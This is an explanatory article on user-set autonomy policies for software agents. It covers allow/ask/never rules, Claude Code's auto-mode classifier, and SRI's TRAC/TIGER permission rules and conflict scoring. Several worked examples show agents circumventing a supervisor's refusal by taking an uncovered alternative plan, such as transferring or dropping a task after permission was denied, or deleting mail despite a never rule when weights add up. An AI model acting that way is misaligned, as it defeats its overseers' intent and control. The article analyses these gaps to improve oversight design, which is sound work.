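# User-Set Policies for Adjusting the Autonomy of Software Agents

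## What is a user-set autonomy policy?

A user-set autonomy policy is a standing rule by which a person sets what a software agent may do without asking. A software agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for example by sending messages, moving files or running code, and chooses its own steps toward a goal. Most agents in 2026 run on large language models, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. Software agents predate these models. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, described two programs at the MIT Media Laboratory, one for handling email and one for scheduling meetings, that learned from their users' past actions and gradually took over the repetitive parts of the work.

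An agent's autonomy is the extent to which it may make decisions without a person's involvement. Myers and Morley (2001) defined it almost identically in *Directing Agent Communities*, a paper from the research institute SRI International. Autonomy is separate from competence, which is how reliably an agent does a given kind of task, or makes a given kind of decision, well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay for developers, stresses this distinction. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a fairly weak one can run unattended on a small, well-defined job. Autonomy also doesn't depend on how many tools the agent has. In the essay's example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs continuously in the background, unsupervised, has a lot of autonomy, and more than an agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback.

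Adjustable autonomy is a design in which an agent's level of autonomy can change while the agent is in use. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, start from a definition in which the level changes "depending on the situation", which doesn't specify who changes it. Under a user-set autonomy policy, the user changes it by writing down in advance which actions or decisions the agent may take alone. Unlike a one-off approval, the rule applies to every case of that kind until the user changes it. A policy also differs from an ordinary mail filter, which tells a program what to do with a message and leaves it nothing to decide.

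Decision theory uses the word "policy" differently, and both uses appear in the same literature. The usual setting there is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy in this sense is a function π from S to A that gives an action for every state, and an algorithm searches for the π with the highest expected total reward. Calling this a "computed strategy" distinguishes it from the rules people write. For a program that handles meeting invitations, a computed strategy might be to wait ten minutes before asking if the user is busy, and to decline if there is no reply within the hour. The algorithm derives these rules from numerical penalties for interrupting the user and for answering late.

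An autonomy policy specifies much less. It gives each of a few classes of action one of three settings (allow, ask or never), but doesn't determine which allowed action the agent should pick. An agent can have both kinds of policy. The person's rules then limit the action set A to the actions the agent may take alone in a given state, and the algorithm optimises over those actions.

### An assistant with three rules

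Take an assistant with access to the email and calendar of someone who works at a company. Its owner has given it three rules:

- File newsletters without asking.
- Ask before sending anything to anyone outside the company.
- Never delete anything permanently.

These are an allow rule, an ask rule and a never rule. Commercial products use similar settings under various names. In the Claude chatbot, the labels are "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey by two University of Washington computer scientists.

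When a trade newsletter arrives, the assistant moves it to a reading folder without notifying the owner. Then a client writes to move Thursday's meeting. The assistant can check the calendar, find a free hour and draft a reply, but it holds the draft until the owner approves because the reply is going to an outside address. Later the mailbox reaches its storage limit. Emptying the trash would solve the problem immediately, but the never rule forbids it, and the assistant can't ask the owner to approve an exception. It must free up space another way or report that it is stuck.

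Much of the day falls outside all three rules. If a colleague sends an invitation, for example, whether the assistant may accept it depends on the default. Myers and Morley assumed what they called a permissive environment, in which agents act alone unless a rule states otherwise. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had the opposite default in early 2026 and asked for approval of each action until the user changed the settings. With the same three rules, the owner's assistant would accept the colleague's invitation under the first default and stop to ask under the second.

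### What the rules are for

People write such rules to compensate for things the agent does badly and to make its behaviour fit their own wishes.

The rule against permanent deletion almost entirely concerns the assistant's competence. Suppose the assistant misjudges one message in five hundred. The owner can find a misfiled message again, but if the assistant deletes messages permanently, the same error rate will sooner or later lose the owner a contract. Maes and Kozierok designed their programs to account for this. The agent computed its confidence in each action it predicted the user would take, and the user set two thresholds for each kind of action. The agent suggested the action if its confidence was above the "tell-me" threshold, and acted without approval if its confidence was above the higher "do-it" threshold. A user could set the "do-it" threshold higher for actions that are harder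 to reverse.

The newsletter rule is mostly a matter of taste. Filing newsletters is easy, and the assistant could presumably do it for anybody. This owner wants them out of the way, but a colleague who reads them would want them left in the inbox.

A rule restricting an assistant's outside mail can serve two purposes at once. It may guard against errors, such as misreading a client's tone or promising a date the team cannot meet, and the owner may also want every word that reaches a client to be their own. One way to tell which purpose a rule serves is to ask whether the owner would keep it for an assistant that never made an error. If not, the rule should loosen as the agent improves; otherwise, a better model is no reason to change it. The text of the rule is the same either way, so it is hard to justify retiring users' rules just because the technology has improved.

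Myers and Morley wanted guidance both to customise agents' behaviour and to improve their results, and the two purposes fit together a little awkwardly in the paper. They assumed that agents' plans cover everything their tasks require, so no agent depends on its supervisor for the knowledge to do its task, and guidance only customises behaviour. They then added that guidance would also produce better results in many applications, because few plan libraries match the experience, knowledge and reasoning of a human supervisor. So an agent may be able to finish a task without guidance but do it better with a rule from someone who knows more.

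Some evidence suggests that ordinary users have both purposes too. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) had people use a website to train an imaginary personal assistant to share their data, with questions on health and fitness, finance, entertainment and other domains. Preferences differed from person to person, and fewer participants were willing to let agents apply permissions automatically if the agents made mistakes. Because the assistant was imaginary, the answers are better evidence of what people want from such rules than of what they would set in practice.

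Records of actual use are harder to interpret. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. The company interprets this as a gradual build-up of trust, which would mean that users were judging the agent's competence. It also notes that the default required manual approval, so some of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences, and the approval rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

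### Who decides how much the agent does alone?

The user, the maker, the agent itself, or a second model that reviews the agent's actions can decide how much autonomy the agent has. The client's request to move Thursday's meeting would have a different outcome in each case.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues for treating autonomy as a deliberate design decision by the developer, who can choose a level even when the agent's abilities and surroundings stay fixed. For example, a developer might ship an email assistant that can draft replies but cannot send them. The user then has to send each reply, and no setting can change that.

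Users who set the rules themselves can base them on things the maker could not know, such as a particular client being touchy about scheduling. But writing rules takes effort. Maes and Kozierok made this complaint about Oval, an earlier system in which users wrote their own rules for sorting mail. The user had to notice that an agent would help, take the initiative to create one, spell out the necessary knowledge in an abstract language, and keep the rules up to date as work habits changed.

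An agent that sets its own autonomy estimates in each case whether to act or hand over control. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) proposed a "competence-aware system", which models its own proficiency at different levels of autonomy, updates that model from experience, and weighs the burden of human help when it chooses a level. They tested the idea on robot delivery and autonomous driving. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* describes an agent that follows a planned sequence of actions, which transfer control of a decision back and forth or change the agent's arrangements with others. For the client's request, the agent might ask the owner, put the client off for an hour if the owner doesn't answer, and then take back the decision. Current products do something looser, without an explicit plan. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice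 as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

An agent with this power can use it to do less or more than it was asked. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe agents that restrict their task because they lack the competence or knowledge for it, and agents that expand it because they see a way to be more useful. They call the agent's initiative necessary "but also dangerous". The assistant that reschedules Thursday and also offers the client a discount is expanding its task.

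A reviewing model approves actions in place of the person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each action before it runs and is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to prompting the person for approval. Anthropic made this mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

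In practice, several of these deciders apply at once, and their order matters a lot. In Claude Code's auto mode, the user's own permission rules apply before the classifier does, except that the product ignores allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run arbitrary code. An administrator can fix the default mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. The user's rules therefore apply within limits set by the maker and sometimes by an employer.

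### User-level and product-level policies

The maker of an agent applies a product-level policy to all users, whereas each user sets their own user-level policy. Michael and Roesner use passport information to show why the difference matters. A maker might block its agent from sending this information to any website except those of recognised airlines. This seems sensible as a general precaution, but it would stop the agent from giving the passport number to a specialist travel service for a user who wants to book through one. It would also let the agent give the number to any recognised airline, even for a user who never wants it shared.

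The maker cannot solve this by editing the list. Adding the travel service pleases the user who books through it but leaves the other worse off than before, and removing the airlines does the reverse. A more competent agent would not solve it either, because the two users want different things done with the same piece of information.

The email assistant's rules divide in a similar way. A maker could ban permanent deletion for everyone and probably hear few complaints. A rule about email to people outside the company is harder to set for everyone, because the maker does not know which company each user works for. Even if it did, a recruiter who writes to strangers all day would find the rule unbearable. There is still a good argument for product-level rules, because they cover the many people who never open the settings. Some agents also serve many people, such as the customer service agent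 in Michael and Roesner's example, whose permissions should not depend on any single customer's intentions.

### Why the question arose in the 1990s

According to *Interface agents*, a review of the field, agents became a separate research field in the middle of that decade. The prevailing style of computing, direct manipulation, required people to start every task and monitor every event themselves, and a growing number of users had no training. Agents were meant to take over some of this work. Maes and Kozierok cite the objection that an agent that is sophisticated and autonomous from the first day leaves its user with a sense of lost control and understanding. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) looked back on a debate between researchers who wanted better tools for direct manipulation and researchers who wanted agents to automate tasks, and used a scheduling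 assistant to argue for combining the two. In 2001, Myers and Morley wrote that most agent frameworks were still either fully automated, with no way for a user to step in, or dependent on human intervention at every step. An email assistant of the first kind would empty the trash without telling the user, and one of the second kind would ask about each newsletter. In response, SRI let agents run on their own by default and gave the supervisor a language for specifying exceptions.

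## How does an agent check a planned action against the user's rules?

A program can check an action against a rule only if both are expressed in the same terms. The owner of the email assistant thinks of "anyone outside the company", while the program has a procedure for sending mail and an address to fill in. The fullest early answer to this problem is Taskable Reactive Agent Communities (TRAC), a framework Myers and Morley developed at SRI. In TRAC, a person called the supervisor assigns tasks to a group of agents and sets rules for how they carry them out. Myers and Morley (2001), in *Human Directability of Agents*, call these rules policies, and the supervisor can define them while the agents are working.

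Their prototype, TIGER (TRAC Intelligence Gathering and Emergency Response), ran in a simulation of a major hurricane in Central America. Each truck or helicopter had its own agent. The agents surveyed roads and bridges, found out which towns needed food, water or medicine, and helped with emergencies and evacuations. A coordinator agent kept a pool of waiting tasks, each with a priority from 0 to 10, and matched them to free vehicles. A vehicle could work on only one task at a time, so many of an agent's decisions were about what to do when a second task arrived. Myers and Morley chose this setting because a human commander could not manage every operation, but the vehicles still needed human supervision.

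### How the agent chooses a plan

TIGER's agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. An agent's beliefs are its records of the state of the world, its desires are its goals, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. The program stores all three as data that a rule can refer to.

The agent doesn't invent its plans. It has a library of them, written in advance as templates with variables to fill in. Each plan has a cue, which is the new goal or change in beliefs that makes the plan relevant, and preconditions, which must hold before the agent can use it. The body of the plan lists actions to perform and further goals to achieve. Myers and Morley (2002), in *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance*, give three simplified plans from TIGER, all with the same cue, the arrival of a task t:

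| Plan | Precondition | Body | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate-Response | The vehicle is available | Mark the vehicle as busy and do t | Adopt |
| Delay-Response | The vehicle is not available | Record t as pending | Adopt, Delay |
| Ignore-Response | None | Record that the agent will not do t | Ignore |

When a task arrives, all three plans (start, queue or ignore the task) are relevant, but only those whose preconditions hold are applicable. An agent can start or ignore the task if its vehicle is free, and queue or ignore it if the vehicle is busy.

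A program called the interpreter runs the agent in a repeating cycle:

1. It collects new goals and changes in the agent's beliefs.
2. It finds the plans in the library that are applicable to them.
3. It selects some of these plans and makes them intentions.
4. It performs a limited number of steps of each current intention, then starts again.

TRAC checks the supervisor's permission rules in step 3, after the agent chooses a plan but before it starts carrying it out. The limit in step 4 lets a truck react to a medical emergency even when it is halfway through a long survey.

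### Which decisions can a person restrict?

Myers and Morley identify three kinds of decision in this cycle: whether to respond to a new goal or event, which of several applicable plans to use, and what values to give the plan's variables. Autonomy in TRAC covers these decisions. The email assistant, for example, might decide whether to answer the client who wants to move Thursday's meeting, whether to propose a new time or forward the message to a colleague, and which free hour to offer.

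The supervisor can limit the agent's autonomy in two ways. Under a permission requirement, the agent must get approval before it takes a certain class of action, such as abandoning a survey with a priority above 3. The agent still makes the decision, and the supervisor can only veto it. Under a consultation requirement, the supervisor makes a certain choice, such as where to put a staging base, and the agent continues the plan from there.

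Earlier systems could also block agents' actions, through what Myers and Morley call authority models. These models were generally static, and their levels of authority often came from an organisation's structure. In TRAC, the supervisor can tighten or relax a requirement during a session, which suits a hurricane response, where the consequences of a mistake change by the hour.

### How does a rule name a class of plans?

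TRAC attaches two kinds of description to plans, in a layer that Myers and Morley call a metatheory. A supervisor could instead list the plans that need approval by name, but that would require knowing the plan library, and the list would go out of date whenever a programmer added a plan.

A feature is a label for an attribute that distinguishes a plan from others for the same task. A library might have two route-planning plans with the same cue and preconditions, one labelled Optimal and Slow, the other Heuristic and Fast. A role describes an object's part in a plan and corresponds to one variable. The route plans might have variables called location.1 and location.2, whose roles are Start and Destination. A rule can then refer to the destination of any route plan, whatever its programmer called the variable. Myers (1996) had earlier described a similar idea in *Strategic Advice for Hierarchical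 Planners*, which let users influence planning software in terms that were meaningful to them.

Features and roles together make up an activity specification, which picks out a class of plan instances (plans with their variables filled in). Myers and Morley define it as a tuple:

α = ⟨F⁺, F⁻, R, φ⟩

F⁺ is a set of required features, F⁻ a set of prohibited features, R a set of roles, and φ a formula that constrains what fills those roles. A plan instance matches α if it has every feature in F⁺ and none in F⁻, has all the roles in R, and makes φ true. For example, the specification

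⟨{Survey}, {Heuristic}, {Start, Destination}, sector(Start) = sector(Destination)⟩

covers every survey plan that doesn't use a heuristic method and that starts and ends in the same sector.

The matching is literal, so small differences in the labels matter. In an example from Myers and Morley, a rule tells agents to adopt medical emergencies involving more than five people. The rule requires the feature Adopt, which both Immediate-Response and Delay-Response have, so an agent that puts the emergency at the end of its queue still complies. A supervisor who wants an immediate response has to add Delay to the prohibited features.

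A bigger weakness is that TRAC does not check the programmer's labels against what the plan does. Suppose the email assistant's owner has a rule about plans with the feature Send. Accepting a calendar invitation usually sends a message to the organiser, but a programmer could easily label that plan Calendar and forget Send. The assistant would then email people outside the company without asking, and the owner could not find the problem by rereading the rule. TIGER largely avoided this difficulty with a tiny vocabulary. Its task-management plans used six features (Ignore, Register, Adopt, Abandon, Postpone and Transfer) and two main roles, the agent's current task and the new one.

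### When does a rule apply?

Plans have preconditions, and rules need something similar to limit their scope. TRAC uses an agent context, which describes the state an agent must be in for the rule to apply. Myers and Morley write it as

κ = ⟨Φ, Δ, A⟩

where Φ is a set of formulas about the agent's beliefs, Δ describes goals the agent has adopted, and A describes plans it is already carrying out. The goals in Δ can have three scopes. The current goal is the one for which the agent is now choosing a plan, the local goals are the current goal and the higher-level goals it serves, and the global goals are all the goals the agent has. The plans in A can only be local or global, because the agent has not yet chosen a plan for its current goal.

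A permission requirement is a pair ⟨κ, α⟩. When the agent's state matches κ, the agent needs the supervisor's approval for any action it is considering that matches α. A consultation requirement pairs κ with a role r. When the agent's state matches κ, the supervisor chooses the value of any variable that fills r. Myers and Morley give the example "When in radio contact, consult when selecting locations for staging bases." Here κ is the agent's belief that it is in radio contact, and r is Staging-Base. If the agent loses contact, the rule no longer applies and the agent picks the location itself.

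This definition is narrower than the informal one. Myers and Morley give several examples of consultation requirements, including an instruction to consult the supervisor about how to respond when a survey fails. That is a choice between plans, but a rule that names a role can only cover the choice of a value for a variable. A permission requirement comes close, since the supervisor could refuse each response until the agent proposed the right one, but the supervisor would never see the options together.

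The context also depends on the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. If a faulty sensor makes a truck's agent believe it has lost radio contact, the agent will choose the staging base without consulting anyone and will still comply with the rule as written.

### Translating a sentence into a rule

Myers and Morley work through the instruction "Seek permission to abandon survey tasks requested by the Ops Manager." The opening words make it a permission requirement, and the rest divides between the context and the class of actions:

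| Part of the rule | Content | Wording it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Context: desire | A goal to carry out a survey request from the Ops Manager, for any location and priority | "requested by the Ops Manager" |
| Action: required feature | Abandon | "abandon" |
| Action: role | Current-Task | The task to be dropped |
| Action: constraint on the role | The type of Current-Task is survey | "survey tasks" |

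The context places no conditions on beliefs or on plans in progress. In the 2002 paper's notation, the class of actions is α = ⟨{Abandon}, ∅, {Current-Task}, type(Current-Task) = survey⟩.

Translating the English sentence requires choosing whether the desire must motivate the action or only be among the agent's goals. In the 2001 version, the desire is the high-level motivation for the action. That works if the truck abandons the Ops Manager's survey because the survey is going badly. But if the truck leaves for a medical emergency, the motivation is arguably the emergency, and the rule might not apply. Giving the desire global scope would cover both cases, since the Ops Manager's request is still among the agent's goals. However, the rule could then also apply when the truck abandons somebody else's survey while it has another request from the Ops Manager outstanding. A more precise version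 would put the requester into the constraint on Current-Task. Most supervisors would probably not notice the difference between these versions until the agent did something unexpected.

The email assistant's second rule is easier to translate. Its context is empty, and its class of actions is ⟨{Send}, ∅, {Recipient}, Recipient is outside the company⟩. The rule about permanent deletion is harder to translate, because a permission requirement always lets the supervisor say yes.

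### What happens when the agent checks a plan?

TIGER enforces permission requirements with metalevel plans, which are plans that control how the agent selects and executes its other plans. The interpreter finds the applicable plans and ranks them as usual, using whatever selection policies are in force. It then does the following:

1. Take the highest-ranked plan and compare it with the permission requirements.
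2. If no requirement covers it, carry it out.
3. If one does, ask the supervisor, and carry out the plan if the supervisor approves.
4. If the supervisor refuses, move to the next plan in the ranking and repeat.
5. Stop when no applicable plans remain.

Suppose a truck is surveying a bridge for the Ops Manager, at priority 4, when the coordinator passes it a request to survey a town at priority 7. The agent has four applicable plans and ranks them in this order: abandon the bridge and adopt the town, transfer the bridge survey back to the coordinator and adopt the town, postpone the bridge and adopt the town, or ignore the new request. The first plan has the feature Abandon, and the agent's current task is a survey for the Ops Manager, so the agent asks for permission. The supervisor refuses. The second plan has the features Transfer and Adopt, which the rule doesn't cover, so the agent hands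 back the bridge survey and drives to the town.

The transfer is fine if the supervisor refused because somebody should survey the bridge eventually. But if the supervisor wanted this truck to finish the job now, the agent has gotten around the refusal without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the supervisor needs three separate rules, one each against abandoning, transferring and postponing the task. Adding Transfer and Postpone to the existing rule's required features would weaken it, because a plan must have every required feature to match, so the rule would cover only plans that do all three at once.

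The order of the steps keeps the number of questions down. The agent asks about a plan only when it is about to use it, so it never asks about plans below the first one it may carry out. In the example, the agent has four plans but asks the supervisor only one question. In the worst case, the rules cover every applicable plan and the supervisor refuses them all, so the agent asks about each in turn and has no plan left to use.

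Myers and Morley describe what happens when the supervisor approves or refuses, but not what happens when the supervisor doesn't answer. With a condition like the one on radio contact, a supervisor could write a rule that lapses when the agent cannot reach anyone. This doesn't help when the supervisor is in contact but busy with another crisis.

The procedure also checks plans rather than individual actions, which limits what it can catch. When a step in a plan is itself a goal, the agent must choose a plan for it, and that choice goes through the same check. Other steps are actions that the agent executes directly, and a rule can catch one of these only if the plan containing it has a suitable feature.

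### The permissive default

Myers and Morley chose a permissive default because they were interested in domains where agents need a lot of autonomy. They expected a person to delegate everything in routine situations and to want more control where a mistake could have severe consequences. The default also relies on their assumption that the agents already have adequate plans for their tasks.

TRAC needs no allow rules because an agent with no permission or consultation requirements is fully autonomous. Each new requirement can only add to the cases in which the agent involves the supervisor. Two permission requirements therefore can't contradict each other, since the agent needs approval for a plan if at least one of them covers it.

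The disadvantage is that the agent is free to act wherever the rules have a gap. If a supervisor forgets to mention helicopters, the supervisor learns what the agents do with them only when they do it. Under the opposite default, the agent would ask first, perhaps unnecessarily. Asking is probably the greater nuisance for newsletters, but it is clearly better before emptying the trash.

In TRAC, a supervisor can get something like the opposite default, where the agent asks before everything, by writing a permission requirement with an empty context and an activity specification that matches every plan. A specification matches every plan if it has no required features, prohibited features, roles or constraints. TRAC has no allow rule, so the supervisor cannot add a second rule to exempt, say, postponing a task. Instead, the supervisor has to add Postpone as a prohibited feature in the original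 rule, so that the rule no longer matches plans with that label. With many exemptions, the rule would become long and hard to read. The language therefore better suits people who want to trust their agents with most things and name a few exceptions.

### Strategy preferences

Supervisors can recommend how an agent should do its work, as well as decide when to involve themselves. Myers and Morley call such a recommendation a strategy preference. One of their examples tells agents to try nongovernmental organisations for information before sending vehicles to towns on the west coast. Another restricts helicopters to surveys in sectors that trucks will probably be unable to reach for more than a week. An agent can follow either rule without consulting a supervisor.

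Myers and Morley define a strategy preference as a pair ⟨κ, α⟩, the same form as a permission requirement, except that α describes plans the agent should choose rather than plans that need approval. The 2001 prototype also let the supervisor mark a recommendation as "should" or "should-not".

For instance, a TIGER supervisor might want vehicles to respond to a medical emergency if it affects more than 10 people and its severity exceeds the priority of the vehicle's current task. The context of this rule is an event of type medical that meets both conditions. The recommended response is any plan with the feature Adopt that creates a new task whose priority equals the severity of the emergency. Severity and priority can be compared because TIGER measures both on the same scale from 0 to 10. An agent surveying a road at priority 6 would leave the survey for an emergency of severity 8, and any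 third task would then be compared against a priority of 8.

How binding is a recommendation? Myers and Morley summarise a strict answer from their chapter "Policy-Based Agent Directability" in the book *Agent Autonomy*. There, strategy preferences act as a filter. The agent finds the rules whose contexts match its current state, discards every applicable plan that fails to satisfy them, and chooses among the rest. If P is the set of applicable plan instances, the agent chooses from

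{p ∈ P : p matches α for every rule ⟨κ, α⟩ whose context κ holds}

A rule has no effect when its context doesn't hold, so the agent satisfies it trivially. In the 2001 prototype, the rules only expressed a preference among the applicable plans, and the agent might be unable to follow a rule, for example because it had no vehicle to send.

The filter version can express the email assistant's rule against permanent deletion. The rule would have an empty context and a specification with Permanent-Delete as a prohibited feature. The agent would discard any plan with that label before ranking the others, and would never ask for an exception. The prototype's version would only rank such plans lower, so the agent could still choose one, which is not what the owner meant. A never rule in TRAC is therefore a strict kind of strategy preference, while an ask rule is a permission requirement. Unlike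 permission and consultation requirements, strategy preferences can produce recommendations that contradict each other or eliminate every plan.

Some instructions do not fit the framework because they concern a group of agents. Myers and Morley give the example of keeping two trucks within 15 miles of headquarters. An agent context describes the beliefs, goals and plans of a single agent, but whether a truck may leave depends on where the others are and what they are about to do. They left this kind of guidance for future work, since it would require agents to coordinate their choices.

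### Adjustable reporting

Supervisors who let agents act alone still need to know what the agents are doing. TIGER's agents report the results of their tasks, problems in carrying them out, and facts of general interest such as damage and emergencies. The supervisor and each of the other relief teams that asked for information can change how detailed the reports are and when they arrive. Reports can come at regular intervals or in response to an event such as a medical emergency.

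Myers and Morley expected these needs to change during a disaster. Early on, a supervisor might want regular, detailed reports to form an overall picture. When a crisis comes, the supervisor needs immediate news about a few activities, and summaries can replace the detailed reports because the supervisor already knows the general situation.

Reporting is especially useful under a permissive default, because an agent that acts without asking gives no warning that a rule is missing. The supervisor may learn of the gap only from a report of what the agent has done. Sending fewer reports avoids overloading the supervisor but makes such gaps harder to spot. TRAC leaves this trade-off to the supervisor.

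### What the SRI papers did not test

Myers and Morley said that human-computer interaction was outside the scope of their work. They wrote that TIGER already showed the value of the approach in helping users manage complex groups of agents, but their evidence was the prototype itself. Neither that paper nor the 2002 paper by Myers and Morley reports a trial with users. Neither reports how often the agents interrupted the supervisor, how many refusals led to a worse plan, or whether the simulated relief effort went better with rules than without them.

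The papers show that the method is technically workable. An agent can compare a plan with a structured rule before acting on it, and the comparison requires no judgement from the agent. The implementation was partial, however. Myers and Morley describe TIGER's support for permission requirements on the agents that control vehicles and communications, but they define consultation requirements without implementing them.

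The largest untested step is translating English instructions into formal rules. Myers and Morley present each instruction beside a formal rule that "could" represent it, and they knew the features, roles and plan library because they had designed them. Nobody tested whether a relief commander, who would know none of this, could write the rule about the Ops Manager's surveys or would foresee that the truck might transfer the task instead.

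SRI later extended the approach to personal assistants, where the same question applies. *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent* (Myers and Yorke-Smith, 2005) describes a BDI agent that performs tasks for a single user and takes guidance from that user as "advice". An office worker has less reason than a disaster-relief commander to learn a formal language, and usually has no programmer nearby to ask which label covers a calendar invitation.

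## What happens when rules conflict or leave the agent nothing to do?

A supervisor who writes enough strategy preferences will eventually write two that conflict, or one that the agent cannot follow at the time. Myers and Morley's earlier filter handled both cases badly. In their 2002 paper on conflicting guidance, they replaced it with a scoring system and let the agent rearrange its current work to make room for a plan that the rules recommend.

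### Direct, indirect and situated conflicts

Rules conflict directly when they make incompatible recommendations about the same goal at the same time. In the simplest case, one rule recommends plan P and another prohibits it. Two rules can also conflict by recommending P and Q when the agent may choose only one response, or by assigning different objects to the same role. For example, the email assistant's owner might set one rule to accept every invitation from the boss and another to decline every Friday meeting. These rules conflict when the boss proposes a meeting on a Friday.

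In an indirect conflict, the recommendations are compatible but the resulting plans interfere with each other later. The owner might have one rule to offer clients the next free hour and another to reserve the next free hour for writing reports. Either plan works alone, but if the assistant starts both, it may book the hour for reports before the client accepts it. Direct conflicts are easy to detect because they appear when the agent chooses a plan, but indirect ones are hard to predict in any system that runs several activities at once. Myers and Morley did not address indirect conflicts.

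A situated conflict can arise from a single rule. It occurs when the rule recommends a plan that the agent's current state blocks, such as sending a truck that is already busy.

### How a filter can remove every option

Suppose the assistant applies the owner's two rules as a filter when the boss proposes a Friday. The rule about the boss eliminates every response except accepting, and the rule about Fridays eliminates accepting. The assistant never answers the boss, which the owner did not want under either rule.

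The same thing can happen to a truck that is surveying a bridge when a medical emergency comes in. Suppose the supervisor has a rule to start on medical emergencies at once. The Immediate-Response plan requires a free vehicle, so it isn't applicable. The agent could still queue the emergency or ignore it, but the filter discards both plans because neither starts the work at once. This leaves the agent with no plan, so it doesn't queue the emergency, as it might have done without the rule.

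### Scoring plans instead of discarding them

Myers and Morley assume that each strategy preference comes with a weight for its importance. For a plan p, let Q⁺ be the set of current rules that p satisfies and Q⁻ the set that it violates. The plan's score is

GRanking(p) = Σ GPriority(q) over q in Q⁺ − Σ GPriority(q) over q in Q⁻

where GPriority(q) is the weight of rule q. The agent prefers the plan with the highest score, even if that plan violates something.

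In the case of the busy truck, the supervisor might have two rules. Rule A, with weight 5, requires the agent to start at once on medical emergencies. Rule B, with weight 3, prohibits dropping a task that is under way.

| Plan | Rule A (weight 5) | Rule B (weight 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the emergency | Violated | Satisfied | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Queue the emergency | Violated | Satisfied | 3 − 5 = −2 |
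| Drop the survey and start on the emergency | Satisfied | Violated | 5 − 3 = +2 |
| Pause the survey and start on the emergency | Satisfied | Satisfied | 5 + 3 = +8 |

The agent pauses the survey. If it could only ignore or queue the emergency, the filter would leave it nothing to do. Scoring would still allow both options but rank them equally, so the supervisor would need another rule, perhaps with a weight of 1, to break the tie.

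If every plan either satisfies or violates each rule, the formula scores a plan as the total weight of all the rules minus twice the weight of those it violates. For example, dropping the survey scores 8 − 2 × 3 = 2. The agent therefore chooses the plan whose violated rules have the least total weight. A rule whose context doesn't hold adds the same amount to every plan's score, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

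When an agent adds up the weights of its rules, several minor rules can outweigh an important one. Suppose the email assistant's rule against permanent deletion has a weight of 10, and three other rules have a weight of 4 each: keep the mailbox below its limit, accept large files from clients, and don't disturb the owner in the evening. One evening the mailbox fills up. Emptying the trash satisfies the three minor rules but violates the important one, for a score of 12 − 10 = +2. Telling the owner scores −2, so the assistant empties the trash. The owner could prevent this by giving the deletion rule more weight than all the others combined, but would have to check the sum again after adding any rule. It is safer to apply never rules first, as a filter, and score only the plans that pass. The filter can still leave the agent with no plan, but an owner who writes "never" has presumably accepted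 that.

### How the agent makes room for a better plan

The agent builds the plans for dropping and pausing the survey when the emergency arrives, rather than taking them from its library. Myers and Morley call these proactive plans. To build one, the agent starts with a plan that suits the goal but has an unmet precondition, here Immediate-Response, which needs a free vehicle. It then looks for a resolution plan, which is meant to make that precondition true. TIGER has two resolution plans for freeing a vehicle. Resolve-by-Delay pauses the current task and records it as pending, while Resolve-by-Termination ends the task and records that the agent will not do it.

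The agent puts the steps of the resolution plan before those of the original plan and combines the two plans' features. The pausing version of Immediate-Response has the features Adopt and DelayCurrent, and the terminating version has Adopt and DropCurrent. Rule B prohibits DropCurrent, so it applies only to the terminating version. A programmer could instead have made "free the vehicle" a subgoal of Immediate-Response. The agent would then choose between pausing and dropping only after committing to the response, too late for the rules to guide its choice between complete plans.

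An agent may need to take extra steps before it can safely interrupt a task. A truck that has already picked up relief supplies, for example, may have to leave them at a local depot for another vehicle to deliver before it can respond to an emergency. Software often recovers from interruptions by returning to a saved state, but a truck cannot undo its journey, so the agent needs steps that lead forward to a safe state. Myers and Morley wrote these steps by hand, which was feasible because TIGER's tasks were independent and had fewer than five subtasks each.

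Because of these costs, TIGER considers a proactive plan only if it passes three tests:

- The current task isn't nearly finished, judging by the expected time remaining.
- The new task's priority is at least as high as the current one's.
- At least one strategy preference applies and recommends the proactive plan.

In the example, rule A meets the last condition. But if the bridge survey were almost done, or if the emergency had a lower priority than the survey, the agent would rule out both proactive plans and be left with the two that score −2, whatever the weight of rule A. The supervisor's weights only affect the choice among plans that have passed the programmer's tests.

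Myers and Morley considered three more general ways to weigh the costs. A single formula could cover every case automatically, but it would have to compare quantities that have no common scale. The supervisor could decide each case, which is flexible but could mean constantly interrupting the supervisor. They preferred to let the supervisor write rules for weighing the costs, and to involve the supervisor when the rules don't settle a case. For example, a rule might allow a task to be interrupted only if the new task has a higher priority and the recovery cost is below 0.5.

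### Can autonomy rules conflict?

Myers and Morley state that rules about autonomy cannot conflict in this way. This is true of TRAC, but only because its autonomy rules are all ask rules and all the questions go to one person.

Even in TRAC, a permission requirement and strategy preferences can together produce a result the supervisor didn't want. Suppose the supervisor requires permission for pausing a task. The truck's agent asks to pause the bridge survey, and the supervisor refuses, wanting the survey to continue. The agent then turns to the next plan in the ranking, which is to drop the survey altogether. If no permission requirement covers that, the agent does it without asking.

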